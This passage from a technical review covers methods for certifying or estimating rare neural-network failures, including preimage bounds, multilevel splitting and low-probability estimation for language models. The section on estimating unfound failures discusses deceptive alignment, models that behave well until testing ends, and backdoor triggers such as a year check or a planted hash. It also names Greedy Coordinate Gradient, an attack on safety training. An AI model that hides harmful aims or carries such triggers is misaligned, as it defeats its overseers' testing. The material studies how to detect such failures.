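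The gradient-based searches that Clement and colleagues replaced can also waste a lot of computing time. When a search finds no violation, an exact verifier runs, and it can take a long time to return a violation that the search missed. Clement and colleagues still use the exact verifier for the final certificate, even with their own enumeration method. They used a certified set to override a small racing car's controller whenever its next action would leave the set, and the car broke no safety constraint on a real track. The proof assumes that a neural network's model of the car's motion is exactly right within the certified set, so it applies only to the model, and the track test is separate evidence about the car.

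### Replacing each relu with two straight lines

Most of this work concerns networks built from relus. A relu is the function relu(t) = max(t, 0), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Linear relaxation replaces each relu with two straight lines, one that is never above it and one that is never below it. Suppose the relu's input t can range from l to u, with l negative and u positive. Then

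αt ≤ relu(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. If the range does not cross zero, the relu is simply t or 0 and needs no approximation.

Suppose a two-input network computes f(x, y) = relu(x) + relu(y), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and an output of 1 or more is unsafe. The unsafe inputs are the triangle with corners at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), plus two line segments with no area. Together they cover 12.5 per cent of the input square.

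Here the upper line is (t + 1)/2, so the score is at most (x + y)/2 + 1. An input can be unsafe only if this bound is at least 1, which means x + y ≥ 0. This region covers half the square, four times the true unsafe area, but the bound proves that the other half is safe. The lower line with α = 1 is t itself, so the score is at least x + y, and every input with x + y ≥ 1 is certainly unsafe. This inner set covers 12.5 per cent of the square, which equals the true unsafe area. It shrinks to 7 per cent at α = 0.8 and is empty at α = 0.

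In a deeper network, the algorithm works backwards from the output. At each relu it substitutes whichever line keeps the bound valid, until it has two linear functions of the inputs, one below the network everywhere in the domain and one above it. Each output condition then becomes a flat cut through the input space, and several cuts together enclose a polytope, a region with flat sides. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the relaxation may add activations that no real input produces, but must never exclude a true one. This property is called soundness. Slack accumulates, however, because the range of each relu depends on bounds that are already loose.

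### Splitting the domain

Cutting the square along x = 0 removes the slack in the bound on relu(x). In the right half relu(x) is exactly x, so an unsafe input must satisfy x + (y + 1)/2 ≥ 1. In the left half relu(x) is zero, so only the top edge, y = 1, remains in the outer set. The outer set falls from 50 to 25 per cent of the square. A second cut along y = 0 makes both relus exact and reduces the outer set to 12.5 per cent, the true size of the unsafe set.

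The edges have no area, but they contain unsafe inputs. At (1, −0.5), for example, the score is exactly 1, so the input is unsafe, but the inner set misses it despite covering 100 per cent of the unsafe area. An inner set can therefore have full coverage by volume without containing every unsafe input. The edges also show why splitting was necessary. The corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are both unsafe, and any polytope that contains them and (1, 1) fills at least half the square, so no single polytope could have improved on 50 per cent.

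Splitting can produce too many pieces to check. A sum of d relus has 2ᵈ combinations of signs, and halving the range of each of an image's 784 pixels would give about 10²³⁶ boxes. Practical algorithms therefore split only where doing so is likely to tighten the bounds most. They can split the range of one input, or split on whether the number entering a particular relu is positive or negative.

### INVPROP

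INVPROP, Kotha and colleagues' algorithm, tightens the relaxation before it splits anything. Earlier methods calculated each ReLU's range from the allowed inputs alone. When those inputs are the entire domain, the ranges are so wide that they are almost useless. INVPROP also uses the output condition to narrow them.

If the threshold in the example is raised to 1.5, the true unsafe set is a smaller triangle, 3.1 per cent of the square, while the plain relaxation gives x + y ≥ 1, or 12.5 per cent. But relu(x) is never more than 1, so an input that scores at least 1.5 must have relu(y) ≥ 0.5. The upper line then requires (y + 1)/2 ≥ 0.5, so y ≥ 0, and the same argument gives x ≥ 0. Both relus are then exact, and the outer set shrinks to the true 3.1 per cent without any splits. With the original threshold of 1, this argument does not shrink the outer set, because of the unsafe corners.

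In a real network, a tighter range in one layer allows tighter ranges in the others, so INVPROP updates the layers repeatedly. On one control problem, this reduced the volume of the outer set by four orders of magnitude. For each face of the outer polytope, INVPROP must find how far the preimage extends in a given direction. Finding this exactly requires deciding whether each ReLU is on or off. INVPROP instead relaxes the problem and solves the dual of the relaxed problem. Every trial solution of the dual gives a valid bound, so the algorithm can stop at any time and still be sound.

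Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a controller with a two-number state and asked which states would reach an obstacle ten steps later. Their outer set had 1.46 times the volume of the true one and took 18 seconds. The previous best method took 43 seconds and produced a set about 4,000 times too large. For a simulated quadrotor with a six-number state, INVPROP's bounding box was more than 250 times smaller than the earlier method's and took a third of the time. The third test used a classifier with an "unfamiliar input" option. The inputs it treated as familiar formed a non-convex set, and a single outer polytope was 4.4 times as large as that set. Dividing the input space into four reduced the ratio to 1.14 and took 12 seconds.

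### PREMAP and patch attacks

INVPROP was designed for outer sets. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes both inner and outer sets, as collections of polytopes that do not overlap. Its algorithm first bounds the whole domain with one polytope, then repeatedly splits the piece with the largest estimated gap between polytope and preimage and bounds each half. It also adjusts the slopes α by gradient descent to enlarge inner sets and shrink outer sets. The user can stop the algorithm at any point and keep a valid answer.

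The table gives results for inner sets. "Coverage" is the share of the true preimage that the polytopes fill. In the digit tasks, the preimage is the set of altered images that the network still classifies correctly. A patch attack can change the pixels in one rectangle to any values.

| Task | Inputs that vary | Hidden neurons | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking space | 2 | 20 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
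| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3 | 21 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 128 | 75.5% | 31 s |
| Joining a lead aircraft | 8 | 512 | 75.0% | 590 s |
| Digits, each pixel changed by up to 0.07 | 784 | 600 | 75.6% | 29 s |
| Digits, each pixel changed by up to 0.09 | 784 | 600 | 75.1% | 366 s |
| Digits, 3×3 patch in the centre | 9 | 600 | 100% | 2.6 s |
| Digits, 4×4 patch in the centre | 16 | 600 | 42.7% | 514 s |
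| Digits, 7×7 patch in the corner | 49 | 600 | 86.1% | 6.2 s |
| Digits, 8×7 patch in the corner | 56 | 600 | 21.4% | 677 s |

Difficulty depends on how many relus have a range that crosses zero, and the number of inputs is a poor guide to this. The method works when all 784 pixels vary slightly but fails when 16 central pixels vary freely, because large changes to a few important pixels make many relu ranges cross zero. Performance also drops sharply as the patch grows. With seven more pixels in the corner, the method goes from 86 per cent coverage in six seconds to 21 per cent in eleven minutes.

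PREMAP certifies its polytopes but not their coverage percentages, which it estimates by drawing random inputs because the volume of the true preimage is unknown. In one test with small changes to every pixel, a leading verifier stopped without an answer after 267 seconds, while PREMAP returned two polytopes in three seconds that covered 100 per cent of the allowed images "up to sampling error". That is useful, but it does not prove that no misclassified image remains, which is what the verifier was meant to establish.

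*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* extends PREMAP to larger image classifiers. After each split, it also tightens the bounds of earlier layers and of the input. It draws fresh samples when a piece is too small to contain many of the old ones, and it chooses which relus to split by how much slack they contribute. The main test used colour photographs of traffic signs with randomly placed patches from 3×3 to 6×6 pixels, a target of 90 per cent coverage and a limit of ten minutes. On a convolutional network, the usual kind for image recognition, the new version reached the target in 358 of 500 cases, against 244 for the old one. Among the 342 cases that needed splitting, the new version reached the target in 185 and the old one in 54.

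This is a large improvement, but nearly half the harder cases still ran out of time. The guarantees are also narrow, because each covers one photograph with the patch in one position. The 108 numbers in a 6×6 colour patch can vary, while the other 2,964 numbers in the image stay fixed. An auditor would need bounds over all 3,072 numbers at once to cover every image that the network misreads as a speed limit.

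### Exact computation and RF-ProVe

Better engineering is unlikely to remove the limit altogether. Finding out whether a network has even one unsafe input is NP-complete, and Marzari and colleagues proved that counting them is #P-complete. The proof rests on the fact that networks can encode logical formulas. With inputs of 0 for false and 1 for true, the expression

1 − relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

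equals 1 if "a or b or not c" holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network can add up one such term for each clause of a formula, and its score reaches the number of clauses only when the inputs satisfy all of them. Each solution corresponds to exactly one "unsafe" input, so a fast way of counting unsafe inputs would also count the solutions of any formula of this kind. No fast method for that is known.

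Exact methods can be slow even on small trained networks, which could be easier than the worst case that hardness results describe. Zhang and colleagues ran an exact method on the collision-avoidance networks, which have only 21 hidden neurons, and it took an average of an hour and three quarters.

RF-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues published in 2025, gives up certainty to gain speed. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network, then trains many small decision trees on them. Each tree cuts the input space into boxes, and the method takes the boxes that contain only inputs with the target output. It then tests each box with n fresh random inputs and discards it if any of them fails. If less than a fraction R of the box really has the target output, the chance that all n inputs pass is below Rⁿ. Setting this chance to δ gives

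n = ln δ / ln R.

With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, each box needs 1,379 inputs. The user can then be 99.9 per cent confident that at most 0.5 per cent of the box is wrong.

On the task of joining a lead aircraft, RF-ProVe reached 90 per cent coverage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, while PREMAP reached 79 per cent with 1,002 polytopes in 656 seconds on the same machine. About 0.3 per cent of the volume of RF-ProVe's boxes was wrong. When Marzari and colleagues skipped the fresh tests, the error rose to 3.4 per cent.

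The method's weaker guarantee is a serious limitation for rare failures. A box certified as safe may contain a small unsafe pocket, which an attacker could look for. The 0.1 per cent risk applies to each box separately, so after a thousand candidates the bound no longer rules out that a bad box has been certified. If one input in a million is unsafe, there is only a 2 per cent chance that any of the 20,000 training inputs is unsafe, so the trees will probably be trained without any examples from the unsafe region.

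RF-ProVe has a theorem about coverage, but it applies only when there are enough training inputs to fill every small cell of the space. With eight input variables and the tree depth used in the experiments, that would take more than a thousand trillion training inputs. The coverage figures in the experiments are estimates from 10,000 random inputs. RF-ProVe can therefore miss rare failures in much the same way as competing samplers.

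### How large a network these methods can handle

Advocates of sampling can reply that a proof about a small network is little help to someone auditing a large one. The published record mostly supports this. The largest network used with these preimage methods is the convolutional one in the extension of PREMAP, which has about 34,000 ReLUs, 28,800 of them in the first layer. The same paper leaves transformers, the architecture behind language models, to future work. A language model with 32 layers and 11,000 feed-forward units in each computes about 35 million activations for a prompt of 100 tokens, about a thousand times as many.

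The literature includes results for larger networks, but on an easier problem. INVPROP helped to verify an object detector with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs. That test checked whether any small change to a given image could alter the result, and did not map a preimage. Of the 116 nontrivial cases, the existing verifier proved 48 within five minutes each, and adding INVPROP proved six more. Kotha and colleagues also note that the time needed to refine every layer this way grows with the square of the network's depth.

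Reviewing the field in September 2026, Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, still describe the computational cost of recovering preimages from trained networks as substantial. Their answer is to build a different kind of model. Its score is the minimum of several terms, each of which rises with distance from its own centre, as in

F(x) = min{x², 1 + (x − 5)²}.

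The inputs with F(x) ≤ 2 can be read off directly: those within 1.41 of 0 and those within 1 of 5. With many inputs, the preimage is a union of ellipsoids. Hess and Feuerriegel prove that such models can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired, though the theorem does not limit how many terms this takes. The approach could suit a new safety filter or a design tool. It helps little with an existing network, because the exact preimage is that of the replacement model, and an auditor would still have to prove that the two models agree everywhere.

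The samplers' argument that constrained HMC can be applied to much larger models is weaker than it looks, because the method's own experiments reached only about a thousand unknowns. Nothing in the algorithm rules out larger models, since it only needs to run and differentiate them, but its guarantee holds only for an infinitely long run. On small controllers and small patches, where both approaches are practical, the certified bound is stronger evidence that no failure has been overlooked.

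## The case for estimating a probability

Anyone deciding whether to deploy a network would want to know how often it fails, which an ordinary verifier does not report. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train one that never makes a mistake, so the manufacturer needs to know whether mistakes are rare enough to accept. Webb and colleagues therefore measure safety by the probability of failure,

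P = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for x drawn from D,

where M is the model, C is a test that returns 1 for a bad output and 0 for any other, and D is the base density.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) use "low probability estimation" to mean estimating P when failures are too rare for random draws to find. Differences between such small probabilities can still matter. Over ten billion uses, a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ leads to about one failure, and 10⁻²⁰ almost certainly to none.

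Failures that are rare under D can also become common when the inputs change, for example because attackers look for inputs that cause failures. Wu and Hilton give this as a main reason for studying rare failures.

### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues estimate P by multilevel splitting, a method that Kahn and Harris published in 1951 for problems of particle transmission. It replaces one rare event with a ladder of easier ones. The user supplies a score s(x) that reaches zero when the model fails, such as the lead of the best wrong label over the right one. For rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to zero,

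P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ the last level before zero).

Take the earlier example of a single standard normal input x and a model that fails when x exceeds 5. The score is x − 5, and the ladder looks like this:

| Event | Probability, given the event above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| x > 1.28 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
| x > 2.33 | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| x > 3.09 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
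| x > 3.72 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| x > 4.26 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| x > 4.75 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| x > 5 | 0.287 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ |

The algorithm sets the levels as it runs. For example, it might draw 1,000 points from D and set the first level at the score that the top 100 reach. It then copies those 100 at random until it has 1,000 points again, and moves each copy by Metropolis steps, rejecting any step that takes the score below the level. The moved points are a sample from D restricted to inputs above the first level, and the score that the top 100 of them reach becomes the second level.

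With 100 Metropolis steps per point, the whole ladder takes about 600,000 runs of the model. If those steps make the points effectively independent, the typical error is about 24 per cent. Random draws would need about 62 million runs for the same accuracy. If the failure were ten times rarer, random draws would need ten times as many runs, while the ladder would need only one more rung.

The points on the top rung are a sample from the unsafe region, weighted by the base density, so the method produces examples of failures as well as the probability of failure. A constrained HMC chain on one surface does not give that probability. Webb and colleagues moved their points with a simple random walk and suggest that HMC could move them faster.

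If the model never fails, the algorithm can never reach a failing input, so Webb and colleagues stop it once the running product falls below a chosen threshold and report zero. A reported zero therefore means only that the estimate fell below the threshold. A positive estimate comes with a failing input, which proves that the model can fail.

The first test of the method used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already checked 500 safety properties of this network and found that 172 could fail and 328 could not. Multilevel splitting classified all 500 correctly, typically in about three seconds each. Random sampling with ten billion draws took about three minutes and missed eight of the properties that could fail. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and agreed with random sampling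 where failures were common enough to compare the two. The preimage methods in the previous section have produced bounds only for far smaller networks, but each splitting estimate covered only inputs near one photograph.

In another experiment, Webb and colleagues tracked how often a digit classifier failed during training to withstand small changes to each pixel. Failures under changes of up to 0.2 became rarer. Under changes of up to 0.3, they became rarer at first, then more common again after about 20 rounds of training. The certification method used for comparison ran out of memory at both sizes.

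Webb and colleagues accept that their measure may be the wrong one when an attacker chooses the inputs. An attacker needs only one failure, and the set of inputs that contains it may have a probability far below the threshold, or even zero. The algorithm also depends on a score that rises as inputs get closer to causing a failure. If a model misbehaves only when the input contains an exact password, a near miss may score no higher than an ordinary input, and the score then can't guide the algorithm towards the password.

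### Four estimators for language models

Wu and Hilton extended the problem to text. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, small enough that the true probabilities could be measured by brute force. A model calculates a raw score, or logit, for each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary, and in these tests it always output the token with the highest logit. A "failure" meant that the model output a chosen target token.

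The inputs came from eight distributions over strings of 21 to 34 tokens:

- hexadecimal characters
- capitalised words from Python code
- Python tokens ending with a colon
- Python tokens starting with "if"
- a line that someone screams in capital letters
- English words
- Spanish words
- a repeated pattern of the form "A for American R for Return"

Tokens at different positions were independent, so most of the strings were gibberish. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on the first four distributions and ran them on the other four only once the methods were final. The results were similar on both sets.

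For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and usually picked 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A target at the bottom of that range appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so even its measured probability is uncertain by about half. The estimators were limited to roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, in which random sampling would usually find no examples.

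Two of the four estimators extrapolate from ordinary behaviour. Gaussian Logit Difference measures, on random inputs, how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit. It then fits a normal distribution to these gaps and calculates the probability that the gap closes.

For each of 65,536 random inputs, Quadratic Logit Decomposition records the vector of 512 numbers from which the model calculates its logits. It splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing the rest. If the parts are also independent, the first part of any vector can be combined with the second part of any other, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these for which the target has the highest logit. By sorting the first parts, the algorithm can count them without checking every pair. The method saves the most samples when both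 parts contribute equally to the failure. About 32,000 samples could then reveal a failure with a probability of one in a billion, whereas the method would still need about a billion if the failure depended on one part alone.

The other two estimators use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a different distribution q that makes the failure common, then weight each failing draw by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution, to correct for the change. For the standard normal input that fails above 5, q could be a normal distribution centred on 5, so that half the draws fail. A draw at 5.5 then gets a weight of e⁻¹⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷. A thousand draws give a typical error of about 7.5 per cent. Random sampling would need about 600 million draws to be as accurate.

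The hard part is finding a good q for a language model. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling keeps the tokens independent and uses gradients to estimate how much each token at each position raises the target's logit on average. It increases each token's probability accordingly and recalculates the averages after every batch of 256 inputs. It can fail when the effect of one token depends on another, for example if the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match.

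Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling allows for such interactions. It samples whole strings from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M_t(x)/T),

where M_t(x) is the target's logit and T is a temperature that controls how strongly the sampler favours high logits. At T = 1, raising the logit by 3 multiplies a string's weight by about 20. The sampler is a random walk over strings, and each step has four parts:

1. Choose one token position at random.
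2. Calculate the gradient of the target's logit at that position, which predicts how much each possible replacement token would change the logit.
3. Draw a replacement, favouring tokens that are common under p and have a high predicted logit.
4. Run the model on the new string, then accept or reject it by the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that searches for prompts to get past a model's safety training. The attack is designed only to raise a score, but the acceptance rule turns the search into a sampler with a known target distribution. If every token made a separate, fixed contribution to the logit, the gradient's predictions would be exact and the rule would accept every proposal. Rejections therefore correct for interactions between tokens that the gradient does not capture.

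The experiment ran 32 of these walks in parallel. Each walk took 1,024 steps to move away from its random starting string and then recorded 2,048 more. The total number of steps was therefore 1.5 times the nominal budget, and every step also required computing gradients.

The method estimates the probability by giving each recorded string a weight of exp(−M_t(x)/T), which corrects for the oversampling of strings with high target logits. The estimate is the share of the total weight held by strings that produce the target. Suppose that T = 1 and a walk records four strings with target logits of 1, 3, 6 and 8, and only the last two produce the target. Those two have weights of 0.0025 and 0.0003, out of a total of 0.42, so the estimate is 0.7 per cent, even though half of the recorded strings produce the target.

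The successful strings, with the same weights, are also a sample from the preimage of the target token. The method therefore samples preimages made of short token strings, as constrained HMC does for continuous inputs, although Wu and Hilton tested only its probability estimates.

They scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is now the true probability and q the estimate. A perfect estimate scores zero. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, while one ten times too low scores 6.7, which suits a safety test because underestimating a danger is usually worse. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The first row shows the best result from giving every target the same estimate, which is about what random sampling achieves on this budget.

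| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods did better than both extrapolation methods at every size. The Metropolis–Hastings method did best on the four-layer model, possibly because, as Wu and Hilton suggest, larger models have more interactions between tokens. Three models are too few to establish a trend. Results also varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, the Metropolis–Hastings method's loss was 0.55 for the "A for American" pattern and 2.30 for the capitalised Python words.

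A second scoring rule, based on squared errors in the logarithm of the probability, implies that even the best method was typically off by a factor of about five on the four-layer model, compared with 14 for giving every target the same estimate. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's raw estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets. An auditor of a large model would not have those true probabilities and would have to use the raw estimates, which would probably be less accurate.

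### Estimating a failure that nobody can find

Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. The centre favours the kind of method that performed worse in their comparison. It explained why in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, published in September 2024.

In adversarial training, testers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and developers train the model on what they find. Users may later try inputs the testers never considered, and attackers may search with more resources. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave well until the test ends. The centre is especially concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model with harmful aims pretends to be safe during training.

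Importance sampling has the same weakness, because it returns zero unless it finds a failing input. Using it in training also adds little, because developers have to find failing inputs and train on them to lower the estimate, which is essentially adversarial training.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that checks whether the year is 2032 and misbehaves if it is. To trigger the misbehaviour, testers would need fake documents realistic enough to pass the check, and an implausible detail, such as the wrong president, might make them fail. Estimating the probability of misbehaviour could be easier. The testers could randomise the president's name and other details, so that a tiny fraction of the documents would pass, even though nobody knew which ones. An estimator that examined the model's internal calculations might then detect the risk even if the misbehaviour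 never occurred in testing.

Wu and Hilton give a theoretical case in which a probability is easy to estimate even though search is impractical. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the hash as random immediately gives an estimate of that code's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶ or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

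This shows that estimation does not always require search, but a low estimate does not guarantee that a system is safe. A developer could plant a trigger by choosing a secret phrase, calculating its hash and making the model misbehave whenever an input has that hash. The failure would have a negligible probability under almost any distribution, but the developer could cause it at will. An auditor would then gain more from discovering that the model contains the trigger than from knowing the probability. The centre relies partly on this point when it argues that estimates need not be precise to expose a deceptive model, as long as they reveal that some conditions would lead it to cause harm deliberately.

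To estimate a probability without search, an analyst must assume something about how the parts of the calculation relate. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and if the conditions are independent, multiplying these estimates gives 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ draws. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

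Wu and Hilton observed this danger in their experiment. When they gave Quadratic Logit Decomposition many more samples, it improved but levelled off at a worse result than importance sampling. They attribute the remaining error to the method's independence assumption, which more samples cannot correct.

The experiment does not settle the argument, though, because it included only targets that 4.3 billion random inputs could produce. The Alignment Research Center's case is about failures that no feasible search can find, whose true probability brute force cannot measure. The centre's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* also acknowledges that more advanced samplers, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, might have beaten the two it tried. For failures that searching can find, the evidence favours importance sampling.

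### From random networks towards trained ones

In 2025, the centre adopted a more concrete goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. The principle is a conjecture that, for any type of network, some "mechanistic" algorithm can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling in about the same time, if it is given a short description of the network's structure.

The centre has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main idea is that the algorithm must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network's known structure suggests an average output of zero, but a hundred random inputs all give 1. Random sampling estimates an average of 1. A mechanistic algorithm changes its estimate only for the hundred inputs it has checked, so its estimated average stays close to zero until it receives an explanation of why the network outputs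 1. This rule makes sense for a model that might behave differently when tested.

The first substantial result came in May 2026, when Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their algorithm starts with a normal distribution over inputs and calculates, layer by layer, an approximate description of how the activations are distributed, without running the network on any input. The description consists of cumulants. The first two orders are the means and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution.

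The network relu(x) + relu(y) from the previous section shows why the higher orders matter. If both inputs are standard normal, the output has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.68. If the network fails when its output exceeds 3, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives a failure probability of 0.38 per cent, but the true probability is 1.80 per cent. A standard correction based on the third-order cumulant, which measures how far the distribution leans to one side, raises the estimate to 1.73 per cent.

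For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was larger for rare events. One version, using as much arithmetic as 5,695 random samples, estimated probabilities near two in a million with a relative error below 30 per cent. It remained better than the alternatives down to probabilities nearly a hundred times smaller.

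These results hold for wide, shallow networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The programs are also often slower than sampling in practice, because Wu and colleagues counted arithmetic operations and did little to optimise running time.

Trained networks are much harder, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of very small models, includes a trained model with only 432 parameters. The centre wrote that matching random sampling on that model with a mechanistic estimate would be a major breakthrough.

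The Alignment Research Center plans to record structure as training creates it and pass that information to the estimator. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers from June 2026, explains why the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, inspecting them would reveal no more than testing the network. The account also says that the centre does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding and using such structure, and describes continued failure as a potential "huge red flag".

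Also in June, the centre opened a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* states that the centre's existing methods break down as networks get deeper. The second phase used networks 16 layers deep and 1,024 units wide and closed to submissions on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

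The centre had also hoped to prove that mechanistic estimates can always do somewhat better than sampling. The squared error of random sampling falls as 1/n after n samples, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic algorithm always improves fast enough to keep the corresponding sum finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture with a counterexample. The speedup exists for some problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which requires an algorithm only to match sampling. It also doesn't rule out much larger gains on networks with a useful structure,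 but the centre will have to demonstrate those gains on trained networks, because no general theorem can guarantee them.

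## Whether the set is smooth and one chain can reach all of it

Brubaker and colleagues' proof that constrained HMC converges requires the surface to be smooth, the surface to be in one piece, and the Jacobian to have full row rank at every point. Newer methods often rely on the same conditions. In *Hard-Constrained Sampling on Embedded Riemannian Manifolds via Adjoint Schrödinger Bridges*, Mosso, Choi and Yang (2026) replace the Markov chain with a learned random process that moves points along the surface, but they still assume all three. Neural networks can violate each condition, even when their inputs are continuous.

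### Corners and flat areas in relu networks

A relu has a kink at zero, so a relu network's output consists of linear pieces that meet at creases. In the earlier network f(x, y) = relu(x) + relu(y), the inputs that score exactly 0.5 form a vertical line at x = 0.5 where y is negative, a diagonal from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5), and a horizontal line at y = 0.5 where x is negative. The gradient is (1, 0) on the vertical line and (1, 1) on the diagonal, so f has no gradient at the corner where they meet.

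A chain almost never lands exactly on a corner, but it has to get round it. Suppose the base density is uniform and the chain is at (0.5, −0.05) with momentum (0, 1) and a step size of 0.1. The step first moves it to (0.5, 0.05), where the score is 0.55, and the correction along the old gradient then takes it to (0.45, 0.05). Its new momentum is (−0.75, 0.75). The reverse step returns exactly to the start and the step preserves volume, so the move is valid. But the total energy rises from 0.50 to 0.91, so the chain accepts the move with a probability of only 66 per cent.

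Shorter steps would reduce this error on a smooth surface, but they don't help here, because a particle that passes the corner halfway through a step gains the same energy however short the step is. Most of the energy gain comes from the co-area weight, which drops from 1 to 0.71 at the corner. The Jacobian is constant within each linear piece, so the weight is constant too and exerts no force on the particle before it reaches the corner. In a network with thousands of relus, a trajectory may cross many corners, but each one probably matters less than in this example, since a single relu usually contributes only a little to the gradient.

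Flat areas are a more serious problem. The inputs with a score of exactly 0 fill the quarter of the square where x and y are both negative. The gradient is zero there, so the projection formula divides by zero and the co-area weight is infinite. Because this preimage has positive volume, a sampler designed for surfaces is unsuitable.

A network without skip connections has a flat area wherever all the relus in one layer are off. Clipping a score to a fixed range or rounding it also creates flat areas. In single-precision arithmetic, a sigmoid returns exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17, which is one reason to constrain log-odds instead of a probability. With several outputs, the Jacobian can lose rank even where no output is constant. For example, if only six relus in some layer are on, ten outputs can move in at most six independent directions.

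### What Sard's theorem guarantees

A critical value is an output produced by at least one input where the Jacobian lacks full row rank. By Sard's theorem, the critical values of a sufficiently smooth function have zero volume in the space of outputs. An auditor who picked a target score at random from a continuous range would therefore get a smooth surface, or no inputs at all, with probability one. For a function with 784 input variables and one output, the classical theorem requires 784 continuous derivatives, and networks built from sigmoid or tanh functions have infinitely many.

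Relu networks do not have even one continuous derivative everywhere, but a simple substitute argument works for a single score. A network with finitely many relus has finitely many linear pieces. The gradient is zero only on pieces where the score is constant, and each of these has one score value, so only finitely many values can have flat areas. In the example, 0 is the only such value.

But auditors do not choose scores at random, and the scores they would naturally choose can be critical values. If a smooth model reaches its highest score at an interior point of its domain, that score is a critical value. The end points of a clipped score usually are too.

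The preimage of a regular value can also be hard to sample if the value is close to a critical one. The earlier test function F(a, b) = b² + a²(a² − ½) has a critical value at 0, where its preimage is a figure of eight. At the regular value 0.0001, the preimage is a smooth loop with a waist only 0.02 wide. The loop bends so sharply there that steps have to be shorter than about 0.02, and the co-area weight is 50, compared with 1.4 at the far ends. Sard's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a sampler can take long steps. It also doesn't guarantee a connected surface, since this function's preimage is two separate ovals for values just below 0.

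### A sampler for surfaces with corners

In *The Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Regular Non-Smooth Models*, Lau and Choi (2026) designed a sampler for surfaces with corners. They study the complexity of statistical models such as the Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The surface they sample is the set of all datasets that give the same fitted coefficients.

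They first show that the co-area formula still holds. It applies to any Lipschitz function, meaning one whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Such functions have a derivative at almost every input, and relu networks are among them. The sampler then takes four steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at several random points very close to the current one, and pick one of these Jacobians at random. Near a corner, the pick may come from either side.
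2. Draw a random move in the directions that this Jacobian leaves unchanged.
3. Project the result to the nearest point on the surface, and stay put if the solver fails.
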